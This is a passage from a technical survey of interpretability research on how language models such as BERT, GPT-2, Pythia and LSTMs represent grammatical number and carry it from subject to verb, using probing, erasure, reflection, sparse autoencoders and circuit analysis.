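A direction that separates singular from plural states may play no part in the choice of verb. To test this, researchers change the hidden state along that direction while the model is processing a sentence, let the remaining layers run as usual, and see which verb the model now prefers. Giulianelli and colleagues nudged an LSTM's states towards the correct number. In later experiments, researchers removed the number or replaced it with its opposite.

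### Erasure and reflection

Let *q* be the direction, scaled to length 1. The product *q* · *h* measures how far the state *h* lies along it. Subtracting that amount once erases the feature, and subtracting it twice moves the state to the mirror-image position on the other side:

$$h_{\text{erased}} = h - (q \cdot h)\,q, \qquad h_{\text{reflected}} = h - 2(q \cdot h)\,q$$

The probe in the earlier worked example had the weights (0.6, 0.8), which already have length 1, and a positive score meant plural. The state (2, 1) scores 2.0. Erasing subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which scores 0. Reflecting subtracts (2.4, 3.2) and gives (−0.4, −2.2), which scores −0.24 − 1.76 = −2.0. The probe now classifies the state as singular with the same confidence as it classified it as plural before. If the model reads number from the same direction, it should now choose "is" instead of "are".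 Neither edit changes the part of the state at right angles to *q*.

These formulas assume that a score of zero lies halfway between singular and plural. If singular states average 1 and plural states average 3, erasure gives every state a score of 0, which is further from plural than a typical singular state. Measuring from the mean state μ avoids this:

$$h_{\text{reflected}} = h - 2\,[\,q \cdot (h - \mu)\,]\,q$$

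A plural state with a score of 3 then moves to 1, where the singular states are. Reflection also assumes that singular and plural are opposites, which may not hold in every model. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in the small model Pythia-70M, plural features steer verbs better than singular ones do.

On a balanced set of sentences, erasure should reduce accuracy to about 50%, and reflection should reduce it to nearly zero. The second result is less likely to occur by accident. Damaging a model tends to make its verb choices random, and should not make them consistently wrong unless the sentences contain attractors that the verb can agree with instead.

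### Erasing number from BERT, layer by layer

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, used erasure to find out where BERT relies on number. They hid the verb in Wikipedia sentences collected by Linzen and colleagues and compared the probabilities BERT assigned to the verb's singular and plural forms. Removing one direction is seldom enough, because a second probe can often still find number in what is left. They therefore trained a probe, removed its direction, and repeated this on the remainder until no linear probe could recover number. At most layers this removed a few dozen of BERT's 768 dimensions. They did this separately for the subject noun and the hidden verb's position.

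The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points. Layer 0 is the word vectors, before any context comes in.

| Layer | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number erased at the subject | 32 | 27 | 28 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Number erased at the hidden verb | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 29 | 33 | 23 |

Removing as many random directions lowered the score by at most 6 points at layer 0 and at most 1 point at any other layer, so the losses do not come from removing too much of the state. Up to about layer 6, BERT needs the number information at the subject. Around layer 8, it doesn't depend on either the subject's position or the verb's alone, and from layer 10 it needs the information at the verb's position.

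Much of the information about number seems to pass from the subject to the verb through other words. When Lasri and colleagues blocked attention from the verb's position to the subject over a range of layers, accuracy fell by about 10 points. When they stopped every token from attending to the subject, it fell by up to 40. In the tiny transformers of Sharma and colleagues, by contrast, the verb marker got the number directly from the subject.

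In BERT, erasing the directions that encode number at nouns did no harm at the verb's position, and erasing the directions for verbs did no harm at nouns. The probes for nouns and verbs pointed in roughly opposite directions in the first six layers and were close to perpendicular in later ones. Spelling could explain the early pattern, since "-s" marks a plural noun but a singular verb. In the grammar-book rule, the subject passes its number to the verb. BERT encodes number differently at the noun and the verb, so some layers must translate between the two codes. A system with rules could do that, but "plural" would not be one symbol with one vector.

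If Lasri and colleagues' model started near the 97% accuracy that Goldberg measured on sentences from the same collection, erasing the number encoding at the subject reduced its accuracy to about 65%. BERT clearly relied on the erased directions, but this does not show that reversing the number they encode would make it choose the opposite verb form.

### Reversing the number in BERT

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, tested this. They found their directions with the same repeated probing, using 4,000 hidden states at a time, and ran each experiment five times with fresh samples. Their edit has an adjustable strength α:

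$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{k} (b_j \cdot h)\, b_j$$

Here *b*₁ to *b*ₖ are the *k* directions, at right angles to each other. With α = 1 the edit erases number, and with α = 2 it reflects it. The largest effects came with eight directions and α = 5, which would take the score in the worked example from 2.0 to −8.0, compared with −2.0 for a reflection.

The test sentences had a relative clause between subject and verb, as in "The author that the teachers admire is happy", and BERT had to choose between "is" and "are".

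| Edit | Correct verbs (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 91.7 |
| Layer 8, subject only | 57.5 |
| Layer 8, all words | 15.4 |
| Layer 12, with directions found at the verb's position | 7.6 |

Directions found at the subject had no effect at layer 12, which agrees with Lasri and colleagues' finding that nouns and verbs have different encodings of number.

Editing only the subject at layer 8 had little effect on average because some sentences contained a second clue to the subject's number. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", for example, the verb "admires" also shows that the author is singular. Reversing the subject's number had no effect on such sentences, even when Hao and Linzen edited "admires" as well, so BERT must have spread the information to other words. In sentences without a second clue, reversing the number of the subject alone in any of layers 0 to 6 brought accuracy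 close to zero.

Hao and Linzen found the same pattern in 25 copies of BERT trained from different random starting values. As a control, they also applied the edit to words that are neither nouns nor verbs and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting words. Perplexity did not change, whereas an edit of the same kind along eight random directions multiplied it by about 53.

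Earlier interventions on BERT had changed agreement accuracy by at most 35 points, so the linear encoding could still have been a minor part of how the model handles number. Hao and Linzen conclude that the linear encoding determines the verb. This is fair for their sentences, but those all follow one template, and the verb is always "is" or "are", two very common words. Wei and colleagues had shown that BERT is often biased toward the more common form of a verb even when its hidden states contain the right number. Hao and Linzen also expect that in natural text, other factors, such as which words usually go together, may affect the choice.

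### One axis in six autoregressive models

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looked for a direction that encodes grammatical number in six autoregressive models, from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Qwen2.5 (32 billion). A "core" is a small set of directions that is both sufficient and necessary for a model to do a task.

The prompts were 1,200 sentence beginnings such as "The key to the cabinets", half with singular and half with plural subjects, and with an attractor of the opposite number. Half served to find the direction and half to test it. For each prompt, Schiffman computed the model's preference for plural verbs from its scores for four words:

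$$f = (\ell_{\text{are}} + \ell_{\text{were}}) - (\ell_{\text{is}} + \ell_{\text{was}})$$

The gradient *g* of this quantity shows how much *f* would change with a small increase in each entry of the last token's hidden state. The method combines this with how the states actually vary. If the gradient were the same for every prompt, the direction would be

$$q \propto \sum_i \big[(h_i - \mu)\cdot g\big]\,(h_i - \mu)$$

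Each prompt contributes its deviation from the average state, weighted by how much that deviation changes the preference for plural verbs. Suppose the plural states deviate from the mean by (3, 1) and the singular ones by (−3, −1), and only the second entry affects *f*, so the gradient is *g* = (0, 1). The weights are then 1 and −1, and the sum is (3, 1) + (3, 1) = (6, 2). The axis therefore points along the difference between the plural and singular states rather than along the gradient. In practice, the axes were very similar to the difference between the two class averages.

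In every model, a single axis in one of the last few layers stood out clearly from all other directions. Schiffman then kept only this axis, removed it, or reflected the states about their mean. The table shows the probability that a randomly chosen plural prompt gets a higher value of *f* than a randomly chosen singular one. Perfect agreement scores 1, chance is 0.5, and 0 means that the model reverses singular and plural.

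| Model | Unchanged | Axis only | Axis removed | Reflected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

Removing the axis pushes the models well below chance, which erasure alone should not do. This is probably because the attractors always differ from the subject in number, so a model that has lost the subject's number and relies on the nearest noun will be wrong most of the time. Reflection therefore adds less to removal than the last column suggests. Keeping only the axis improves the score because it discards the attractor's influence. When Schiffman also ran the tests on prompts in which the two nouns varied independently, the axis was again both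 sufficient and necessary. The direction that the output layer uses to separate the verb forms was sufficient, but removing it did not destroy agreement.

For the prompt "The key next to the cabinets", reflection lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Schiffman also let the models write whole passages under this edit. The procedure changed the state only when "is", "are", "was" and "were" had a substantial share of the probability for the next word, and then just enough to reverse the preference. GPT-2 Medium, continuing the opening of the American Declaration of Independence, wrote "all men is created equal, that they is endowed by their Creator". Llama 3.1 wrote "artificial intelligence have already made great strides". The axis had been computed only from forms of "to be", so the wrong "have" is evidence that it does more than switch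 between "is" and "are".

Directions in different models cannot be compared entry by entry, because a GPT-2 Small state has 768 entries and a Qwen2.5 state has 5,120. Schiffman instead placed the same prompts on each model's axis and correlated their positions. The correlations were 0.92 to 0.97 among the three GPT-2 models and 0.62 to 0.94 in comparisons involving other families. Some correlation is unavoidable, since any two models that handle number will put singular prompts at one end and plural prompts at the other. But the correlations stayed positive after Schiffman removed the effect of the subject's and the attractor's number, so the models also agree to some extent on which prompts are more strongly plural, though this is a weaker kind of sharing than a common mechanism.

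In GPT-2 Large and Gemma 2, the axis came from the last layer, which also limits the conclusion. The final step from hidden state to verb is a weighted sum, so some direction at that layer must be able to reverse the choice. The axis may therefore be better described as "a plural verb comes next" than as "the subject is plural". Its value still had to come from the subject, since the attractor in these prompts has the opposite number.

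### German articles and the difference between a feature and a form

English makes it hard to separate the feature plural from the word "are", because in the third person the two nearly always go together. In German, one article serves several combinations of gender and case:

| | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |
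| Feminine | die | die | der | der |

The German article *der* is used for a masculine subject and for a feminine noun in the dative or genitive. Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) used this overlap in *Understanding or Memorizing?* to ask whether models have a rule for choosing the article from gender and case, or store associations between particular articles and contexts.

They changed the model's weights rather than its hidden states. They hid the article in a sentence and computed the weight changes that would make the correct article more probable, and those that would make a wrong article more probable. They then trained a small network to compress the difference between these changes into a single number and to turn that number back into a weight change. Each network learned to switch between two cells of the table, for instance between *die* in the feminine accusative and *der*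 in the feminine genitive. Its training data also included the other cells, for which the target was no change.

Changing a model's weights should have different side effects depending on whether the model has learned a rule or an association. Suppose we change the weights so that *die* becomes more likely in the feminine genitive. If the model computes gender and case separately, this should not affect masculine subjects, which take *der* for an unrelated reason. If the model has instead learned something like "*der* and *die* compete here", the change will affect every place where *der* is correct.

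In GermanBERT, this change raised the probability of *die* by 1.85 percentage points in the feminine genitive, by 1.40 in the feminine dative and by 0.66 for masculine subjects. In text without articles, the probability rose by 0.18 points. Most shifts in the study were smaller than one point because Drechsel and colleagues accepted only changes that preserved 99% of the model's general language ability. The shifts were consistent in direction. Across the whole table, some stayed within a gender or case, as a rule would predict, and others followed the article.

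Drechsel and colleagues also compared the 1,000 weights that each switch affected most. Averaged over six models, the largest overlap between switches involving the same two articles was 75% to 90%, compared with 39% for a control group of switches with different articles. They conclude that the models at least partly store associations rather than relying purely on a rule.

The spillover shows that the switches share machinery tied to the article, but that machinery could apply after a rule or replace it. Even a program with perfect variables for gender and case needs a last step that turns several cells of the table into the same word. If changing the weights affects the part of the network that produces *der*, it will affect every cell with *der*, even when an earlier rule is intact.

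The design has other weak points. The automatic labels for gender and case were right in 82% of a sample that the researchers checked by hand. A left-to-right model predicts the article before it reaches the noun, so Drechsel and colleagues had to add a small classifier to GermanGPT-2 and to a Llama model with 3.2 billion parameters. The Llama model showed the least spillover, which may mean that larger models depend less on associations, but it is only one model. A table of twelve cells is easy to memorise and a larger system might not be, so the results don't justify their suggestion that more complex grammatical systems must be memorised too if this small one is.

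The German results reveal an ambiguity in the English reflection experiments. When reflection turns "is" into "are", it may have changed the subject's number or only the preference for one word form over another. Schiffman's result with "have" suggests that the effect is broader than a single word. Distinguishing a change in number from a general preference for plural-looking verbs requires editing earlier, at the subject, as Hao and Linzen did in the lower layers.

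### Edits that work through a dormant pathway

An edit can also change the verb as expected without changing anything the model normally uses to choose it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed how this can happen in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* For example, hidden states might have two entries. The first is −1 for singular subjects and +1 for plural ones, but no later part of the model uses it. The second is 0 for every ordinary sentence, but a positive value would make the model choose "are" and a negative value "is". Neither entry affects the verb in ordinary sentences, so the model must get the verb's number from elsewhere.

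Reflecting the singular state *h* = (−1, 0) along the diagonal direction *q* = (1, 1)/√2 adds (1, 1), since *q* · *h* = −1/√2, and gives the new state (0, 1). The second entry is now positive, so the model chooses "are". The diagonal direction separates singular from plural, and reflecting along it reverses the verb, but the model never used it. The edit moved the difference in the first entry, which is disconnected from the output, into the second, which is normally dormant.

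Makelov and colleagues found a case like this in a real model. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The researchers trained a direction in one layer's small neural network to swap the names, although earlier work had found that this network contributes almost nothing to the task. Swapping the activity along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but swapping the network's entire activity did not reduce it.

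A more charitable reading is that the layer contains two real signals that normally cancel out, and the edit changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because it would require such cancelling pairs in nearly every layer between two parts of a model that communicate. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that effects of this kind can still be meaningful. Either way, the model doesn't produce this effect on ordinary sentences.

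### Controls for the detour

In the two-entry example, a direction computed from the states alone would have avoided this error. The difference between the average plural state (1, 0) and the average singular state (−1, 0) is (2, 0), which is zero in the dormant entry. Reflecting along it leaves the output unchanged, which is the correct result. The diagonal direction appears only when the direction is trained to change the output. Schiffman's formula uses the gradient, but it builds the axis from deviations that occur in real states, so it too would give the dormant entry no weight.

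In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) measured how much this matters in practice by comparing learned directions with whole-state patching, which replaces the entire hidden state at one position with the state from a second sentence, such as one with a plural subject. Patching involves no training, so its effect comes from the network itself. They show that, to a first approximation, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of swapping the whole. If swapping the whole state shifts the model's preference by 4 units and swapping along one direction shifts it by 6, swapping the rest must shift it by about 2 in the opposite direction. A very large effect therefore doesn't show that the direction is an especially pure version of the feature.

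The learned directions came from distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until swapping along it makes the model produce the other sentence's answer. On six number-agreement tasks in fourteen models, swapping along the direction at the final state always had a larger effect than replacing the whole input, typically 1.2 to 2.1 times as large, depending on the model. Tanyel and Ayvaz checked that the excess was not caused by the sentence pairs also differing in their nouns. Most of it disappeared when they trained the direction to match the whole-input effect instead of maximizing its effect.

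Inside the network, the comparison can show that an edit works through a path the model doesn't normally use. Across all tasks in six small models, they found 4,300 places where patching the whole state had no significant effect but patching a learned direction did. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the whole input, but some were large. Many arose because the edit made later words attend more to the edited position than they normally would. Freezing the attention weights at their original values removed about three quarters of the total effect at these places.

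They therefore recommend measuring the effect of whole-state patching at the same place and reporting the learned effect as a multiple of it. They advise against treating a place as part of the model's normal route if only the learned direction has an effect there. Repeating the edit with frozen attention shows how much of the effect depends on redirected attention. Unlike the learned direction, the difference between class averages had an effect close to that of whole-state patching in their experiments.

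By this standard the older studies look fairly good. Lasri and colleagues and Hao and Linzen both found their directions with probes, which are trained on the states and never on the verb choice. Their results agree that number is encoded at the subject in the lower layers and at the verb in the upper ones. There is no reason to expect a dormant pathway to follow the sentence's information from one word to another. The weakness is the size of Hao and Linzen's edit, since α = 5 moves states far outside the range that ordinary sentences produce. Neither study compared its edit with whole-state patching.

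### Which of the four tests a clean edit passes

A result is clean if reflection switches the verb between singular and plural, random directions and unrelated words show no comparable effect, and the effect of reflection is no larger than that of swapping the whole state. Such a result passes the third test, of whether the model uses the feature.

For the second test, binding, the location of the edit matters. Hao and Linzen's edit of all words at layer 8 changed the number encoding at both the subject and the attractor, so it cannot show that BERT keeps the two apart. Their edit of the subject alone in the lower layers is better evidence, because the verb followed the subject while the attractor stayed the same. But keeping the nouns apart is easy in those layers, since each still has its own hidden state. It is harder at the last token of "the key to the cabinets", where one vector has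 to hold the number of both nouns. Schiffman reversed the verb's number by editing that vector. A full test would also check that the attractor's number survives the edit, which would be closer to the role–filler edits that researchers have tried on symbol-like structures.

Abstraction and extension depend on whether a direction found with some material works on other material. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) tested this most extensively in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*. In four models with 1 to 3.5 billion parameters, they trained single directions for subject–verb number in one language, on pairs such as "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are", and applied them in other languages. The directions had a consistently larger effect on verbs in those languages than on the controls. One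 control kept the sentence beginnings but replaced the verbs with arbitrary words, "dog" after the singular and "run" after the plural. Another applied the directions to unrelated constructions. Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar.

The researchers wondered whether the directions had only matched up words that translate each other. The directions also broadly worked with grammatical continuations that were not in their training, which is evidence against this. But Tanyel and Ayvaz found that this training method inflates effects, and tests with arbitrary labels do not detect that problem. Such tests can identify a direction that pushes the model towards any word, but not one that activates a dormant pathway to real verbs. The transfer is therefore better evidence that the languages share some route to the verb's number than that the models normally use it.

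## Units, features and circuits that carry agreement

Reversing a direction in the hidden states can change the verb, but it does not show which parts of the network recorded the subject's number or moved it to the verb's position. To find those parts, researchers have examined individual entries of the hidden-state vectors and features that a second network extracts from those vectors. They have also traced circuits, sets of connected parts that together produce a behaviour. The case for symbols would be simplest if one part represented "plural" for every noun and construction.

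### Number units in older networks

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied the same LSTM that Giulianelli and colleagues had probed. They set each of its 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and measured how often the network still chose the right verb form. Only two of these changes consistently reduced accuracy to about chance on sentences with a misleading noun between the subject and the verb. Without unit 776, accuracy on beginnings like "the boys near the car" fell from 92.0% to 48.0%, while accuracy with singular subjects hardly changed. Without unit 988, accuracy on "the boy near the cars" fell from 87.2% to 54.2%, while accuracy with plural subjects hardly changed. Removing either unit made no difference when the verb came right after its subject.

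In the two number units, the gates let the memory cell store the subject's number, mostly blocked later nouns, and preserved the stored value until the verb. Many other units carried number, but only that of the most recent noun. This explains why Giulianelli and colleagues found that number was encoded one way around the subject and in a more durable way after it.

This works only if the number units receive a signal when a noun is the subject. Lakretz and colleagues found a likely source of that signal in unit 1150, which has strong connections to the number units. Its activity followed the dependency between the main subject and its verb, and a follow-up, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), stresses that this held across various constructions. The LSTM therefore seems to bind number to the subject by timing. The cell stores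 the number of whichever noun is present when its gate opens.

Transformers have no such gates. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, looked for the responsible neurons in GPT-2 and two other transformers with a method called causal mediation analysis. They first ran the model on "The mother behind the cars" and computed the ratio

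$$y = \frac{P(\text{approve})}{P(\text{approves})}$$

which is small if the model prefers the right form. They then changed "mother" to "mothers" and recorded the value of one neuron. Finally, they ran the original sentence again with only that neuron set to the recorded value. The neuron's indirect effect is the relative change in *y*. If the ratio rises from 0.10 to 0.15, for example, the effect is 0.5.

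In GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, the effects followed one of two patterns. When the verb came right after its subject, the effects grew steadily towards the top layers. When anything separated the two words, even a single adverb, the effects peaked at the bottom and again in the upper middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Finlayson and colleagues infer that these models have two agreement mechanisms, one of which operates only when subject and verb are adjacent. XLNet, which learns from text in many different word orders, showed a single pattern.

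They also compared the most influential 5% of neurons across constructions. In GPT-2 Medium, constructions that linguists would consider similar shared more of these neurons. This result comes from the layer, out of 24, that best matched the expected similarities, so it is the most favourable case.

### Units that respond to agreement errors

If separate constructions share neurons, separate kinds of agreement might too. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the 67 sets of minimal pairs in BLiMP, using seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. The method comes from neuroscience, where researchers find the brain regions for faces by comparing responses to faces and to other objects.

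Here, a unit is one entry of one layer's output. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 1,600 entries each, or 76,800 units. For each set of pairs, the researchers recorded the absolute value of every unit at the last token of each sentence. They used a t-test to find the units whose absolute values differed most reliably between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and kept the top 1%.

The selection was stable. Selecting units separately on two halves of the same set gave two groups that shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the set. Random choice would give an overlap of 1%, and a control with shuffled labels on grammatical sentences gave about 1%.

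To test whether the units matter, Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected them on half of the pairs, set them to zero, and measured accuracy on the other half. Accuracy fell by 7.61 percentage points on average, compared with 1.68 for a random 1% of units. The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 | 4.13 |
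| Llama 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.92 |
| Falcon3 | 3.2 | 5.28 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 | 5.54 |
| Gemma 3 | 4.3 | 20.91 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 6.9 | 0.76 |
| Mistral | 7.2 | 12.72 |

Without Gemma and Mistral, the average loss would be 3.9 points. The kind of ablation also matters. Zero may be an unusual value for a unit, so Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated the test with each unit set to its average value on grammatical sentences. The loss was then 7.88 points for the selected units and 5.82 for random ones, a much smaller gap. The selected units contribute to the models' judgements, but many other units contribute nearly as much. These figures are also averages over all 67 sets, most of which do not test agreement.

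### Is agreement a category for the models?

The overlap between sets is the more distinctive result. The table shows the average share of one agreement set's top units that are also top units for another set.

| Compared with | Shared units (%) |
|---|---|
| Random units | 1 |
| Phenomena other than agreement | 6–8 |
| Other types of agreement | 15–23 |
| Same type: words like "herself" | 23 |
| Same type: subject and verb | 40 |
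| Same type: determiner and noun | 69 |

BLiMP groups its sets into 12 categories taken from linguistic theory. For most categories, such as quantifiers and ellipsis, the theory does not predict well which units overlap. The three agreement categories are the clear exceptions, and their units overlap with one another about two to three times as much as with those of any other category. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a meaningful category for the models.

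One of their controls makes this conclusion less secure. They replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, so that only the meaning changed, and selected units that distinguished the two versions. These units overlapped with the agreement units by 13.33%, which is only slightly below the lowest overlap between types of agreement and above the overlap with other grammatical phenomena. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to any out-of-place word, rather than specifically to a mismatch in number.

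Another limit on what the category can consist of is that the selection method finds units that distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, often at the full stop, after the model has processed the verb. As with probes for agreement errors, a unit can be selected without recording singular or plural at all, so the shared units need not be the ones that carry number to the verb. Kryvosheieva and colleagues did not test whether removing only the shared units impairs every kind of agreement, and they list that experiment as future work.

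They repeated the analysis in Russian and Chinese with Gemma alone. In both languages, some but not all agreement categories were again among the most coherent. On average, Russian agreement units overlapped 9.99% with English ones, and Chinese units 2.22%, which is barely above chance. The low Chinese figure is less surprising because the Chinese tests mostly concern different relations, such as the match between a noun and its classifier, a word that comes between a numeral and a noun and depends on what the noun refers to.

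For subject–verb number, they could compare many more languages. The overlap in units between two languages ranged from zero, for pairs such as Tamil and Breton, to 71.84% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech. Across 57 languages with complete grammatical descriptions, languages with more similar syntax shared more units.

Partial overlap supports treating agreement as a statistical category, since knowing that two phenomena are both agreement helps predict that they share units. But if a single agreement procedure handled both "these cabinets" and "the keys are", we would expect much more overlap than a quarter. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which examines single entries, could miss a shared direction spread thinly over many of them.

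### Sparse autoencoders

Single entries have a further problem. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, mention a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Sparse autoencoders try to separate such mixtures. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a hidden state as a short list of active features. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) gives the usual form:

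$$a(h) = \sigma(W h + c), \qquad \hat{h} = b + \sum_f a_f(h)\, d_f$$

Each feature *f* has a direction *d* and an activation *a*, which is zero or positive. The function σ sets nearly all activations to zero, for instance by keeping only the largest few. The autoencoder always adds the constant vector *b*. Training adjusts these parameters until the rebuilt state is close to the original.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *b* is (0, −1) and there are three features: "animal" with direction (1, 0), "tool" with (−1, 0) and "plural" with (0, 1). The state for "dog", (2, −1), is then *b* plus 2 × animal. The state for "dogs", (2, 1), is *b* plus 2 × animal plus 2 × plural, and the state for "hammers", (−2, 1), is *b* plus 2 × tool plus 2 × plural. The autoencoder has turned each vector into a short list that looks much like a list of symbols. Real autoencoders have thousands of features,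 and researchers have to name each one by examining the words that activate it most. The method's usefulness is still debated, as *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) notes.

### From a plural noun to a plural verb

Solinsky and Pakhomov's *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* gives the most detailed account of how grammatical number passes from subject to verb. They trained autoencoders on each component of Pythia-70m, a six-layer model with 70 million parameters, and looked for features that carry number in pairs such as "The dog that the woman sees" and "The dogs that the woman sees".

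A feature first had to take clearly different values in the singular and plural sentences. Solinsky and Pakhomov then copied its value from one sentence of a pair into the other and measured how far the model's preference moved:

$$\text{strength} = \frac{\text{preference after the swap} - \text{preference before}}{\text{preference in the other sentence} - \text{preference before}}$$

A strength of 0 means the swap did nothing, and 1 means it had the same effect as changing the noun. They kept features with a strength above 0.2. The preference covers 367 pairs of verb forms, because a feature that affects only "is" and "are" might relate to phrases like "is walking" rather than to number. They applied the same formula to pairs of features to see whether changing one changed another further along.

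For "The dogs that the woman sees", the route begins at "dogs", where the word's vector and the first layer activate several plural-noun features. The number then reaches the last token, "sees", in two ways:

- **In one step.** Attention in the last layer brings the number directly from "dogs" to "sees" and activates a plural-verb feature there. A single attention head accounts for 56% of this connection.
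- **In two steps.** Attention in the third layer first takes the number to the token right after the subject, "that". A singular feature there normally suppresses a plural-verb feature in the fifth layer. A plural subject switches the singular feature off, so the plural-verb feature can become active at "sees".

At the output, Pythia-70m favours singular verbs such as "has" and "contains" unless plural features suppress them. Other features promote plural verbs directly but have less effect. When the verb comes right after its subject, as it would after "The man that the dogs", the model needs no attention step because the subject's grammatical number is already represented at the last token. Finlayson and colleagues inferred a similar separate mechanism for adjacent subjects in GPT-2.

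The two-step route also explains some attraction errors. After a plural main subject, the plural-verb feature appears on every token of the relative clause, including the one just before the clause's own verb. In "The lawyers that the minister", it pushes the model towards a plural verb although "minister" is singular. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed the feature at that token, the model's preference moved back towards the singular. Pythia-70m can thus keep the two subjects' numbers in different features while the wrong one still affects its choice of verb.

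Several promising features failed a closer check. One fifth-layer feature strongly promoted plural verbs when the researchers activated it at the last token of the relative-clause sentences. Without this intervention, however, its value there followed the number of the noun inside the clause, "woman", rather than the main subject, "dogs", so the model doesn't use it to make the main verb agree. Makelov and colleagues described the same gap between what an edit can do and what a model does. Solinsky and Pakhomov concluded that a feature must also take the right values when the model runs normally.

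The method also doesn't show how the model finds the subject. On a symbolic account, the query and key vectors that direct attention would encode something like "subject of this verb". Solinsky and Pakhomov trained an autoencoder on these vectors and removed its features one at a time from an important head. About 11% of the features weakened the connection by more than half when removed, but so did 11.6% of random directions, and the researchers abandoned this part of the analysis.

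### Is the singular a default?

Nearly all the noun features that Solinsky and Pakhomov found were active for plurals and inactive for singulars. They take this to mean that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the default, as many linguists think human languages do. To check this in larger models, they trained autoencoders on the word vectors of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B and tested every feature. This check covers only the word vectors, not how the models carry number from the noun to the verb.

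The table gives the strength of each model's most influential plural feature. "Remove" means lowering the feature on a plural subject, and "add" means raising it on a singular one.

| Sentence type | Pythia-70m, remove / add | Gemma 2 2B, remove / add | Llama 3.1 8B, remove / add |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The dogs in the park" | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.47 / 0.25 | 0.33 / 0.67 |
| "The dogs that the woman sees" | 0.64 / 0.21 | 0.56 / 0.26 | 0.46 / 0.69 |
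| "The man that the dogs" | 0.74 / 0.19 | 1.10 / 0.37 | 0.88 / 0.96 |

Two asymmetries need separate explanations. One is that plural features are common and singular ones rare. This could come from the autoencoder, because its activations cannot be negative. In the invented example, singular nouns had −1 in the second entry and plural nouns +1, so the code was symmetrical. With *b* at (0, −1), the autoencoder needed only a plural feature. With *b* at (0, 0), it would have needed both, and every singular noun would have added one more feature to the short list. With *b* at (0, 1), it would have needed only a singular feature. Leaving one value unmarked keeps the list shorter, and leaving the more common value unmarked shortens it most. If singular nouns are more common in the training text, the autoencoder would tend to mark the plural even if the model treated the two alike.

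The other asymmetry is harder to explain this way. Removing a plural feature and adding it shift the state by the same amount in opposite directions. If later layers responded in proportion, the two effects would be equal in size. In Pythia and Gemma, removing the feature had a much larger effect, which is evidence that these models treat singular and plural differently. In Llama, adding the feature had the larger effect. Llama also had one singular noun feature, and Pythia had singular noun features when the relative clauses were longer.

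Finlayson and colleagues found that GPT-2 always preferred the correct verb form more strongly after plural subjects. They suggested that plural verbs might be its default, since English marks the singular on verbs ("runs" versus "run"). The evidence does not support one default for all models.

The plural features also differ in meaning. In Pythia-70m, one is most active on nouns for people, such as "women", "workers" and "voters", another on nouns for objects, such as "lamps", "trucks" and "tables", and a third on words from art, learning and religion, such as "poems", "scholars" and "churches". The model may have several separate plurals, or the autoencoder may have created the split, since it can represent a word like "women" with one active feature for "plural person" instead of two for "person" and "plural". Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their autoencoders divided some features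 that belong together. The larger models each had one dominant plural feature in all three sentence types, which fits this suspicion but could also mean that larger models have a more unified plural.

### A circuit of 18 neurons

Small circuits can also be found without autoencoders. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) worked directly with neurons in the small networks inside each transformer layer. They studied Pythia-1b, which has 16 layers, on pairs like "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet".

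They scored candidate parts on two measures based on *G*, the average log ratio between the probabilities of the singular and plural verb. A part is necessary if *G* falls towards zero when its activity is fixed at the average. It is sufficient if copying its activity from the plural sentence moves the singular sentence's *G* towards the plural value:

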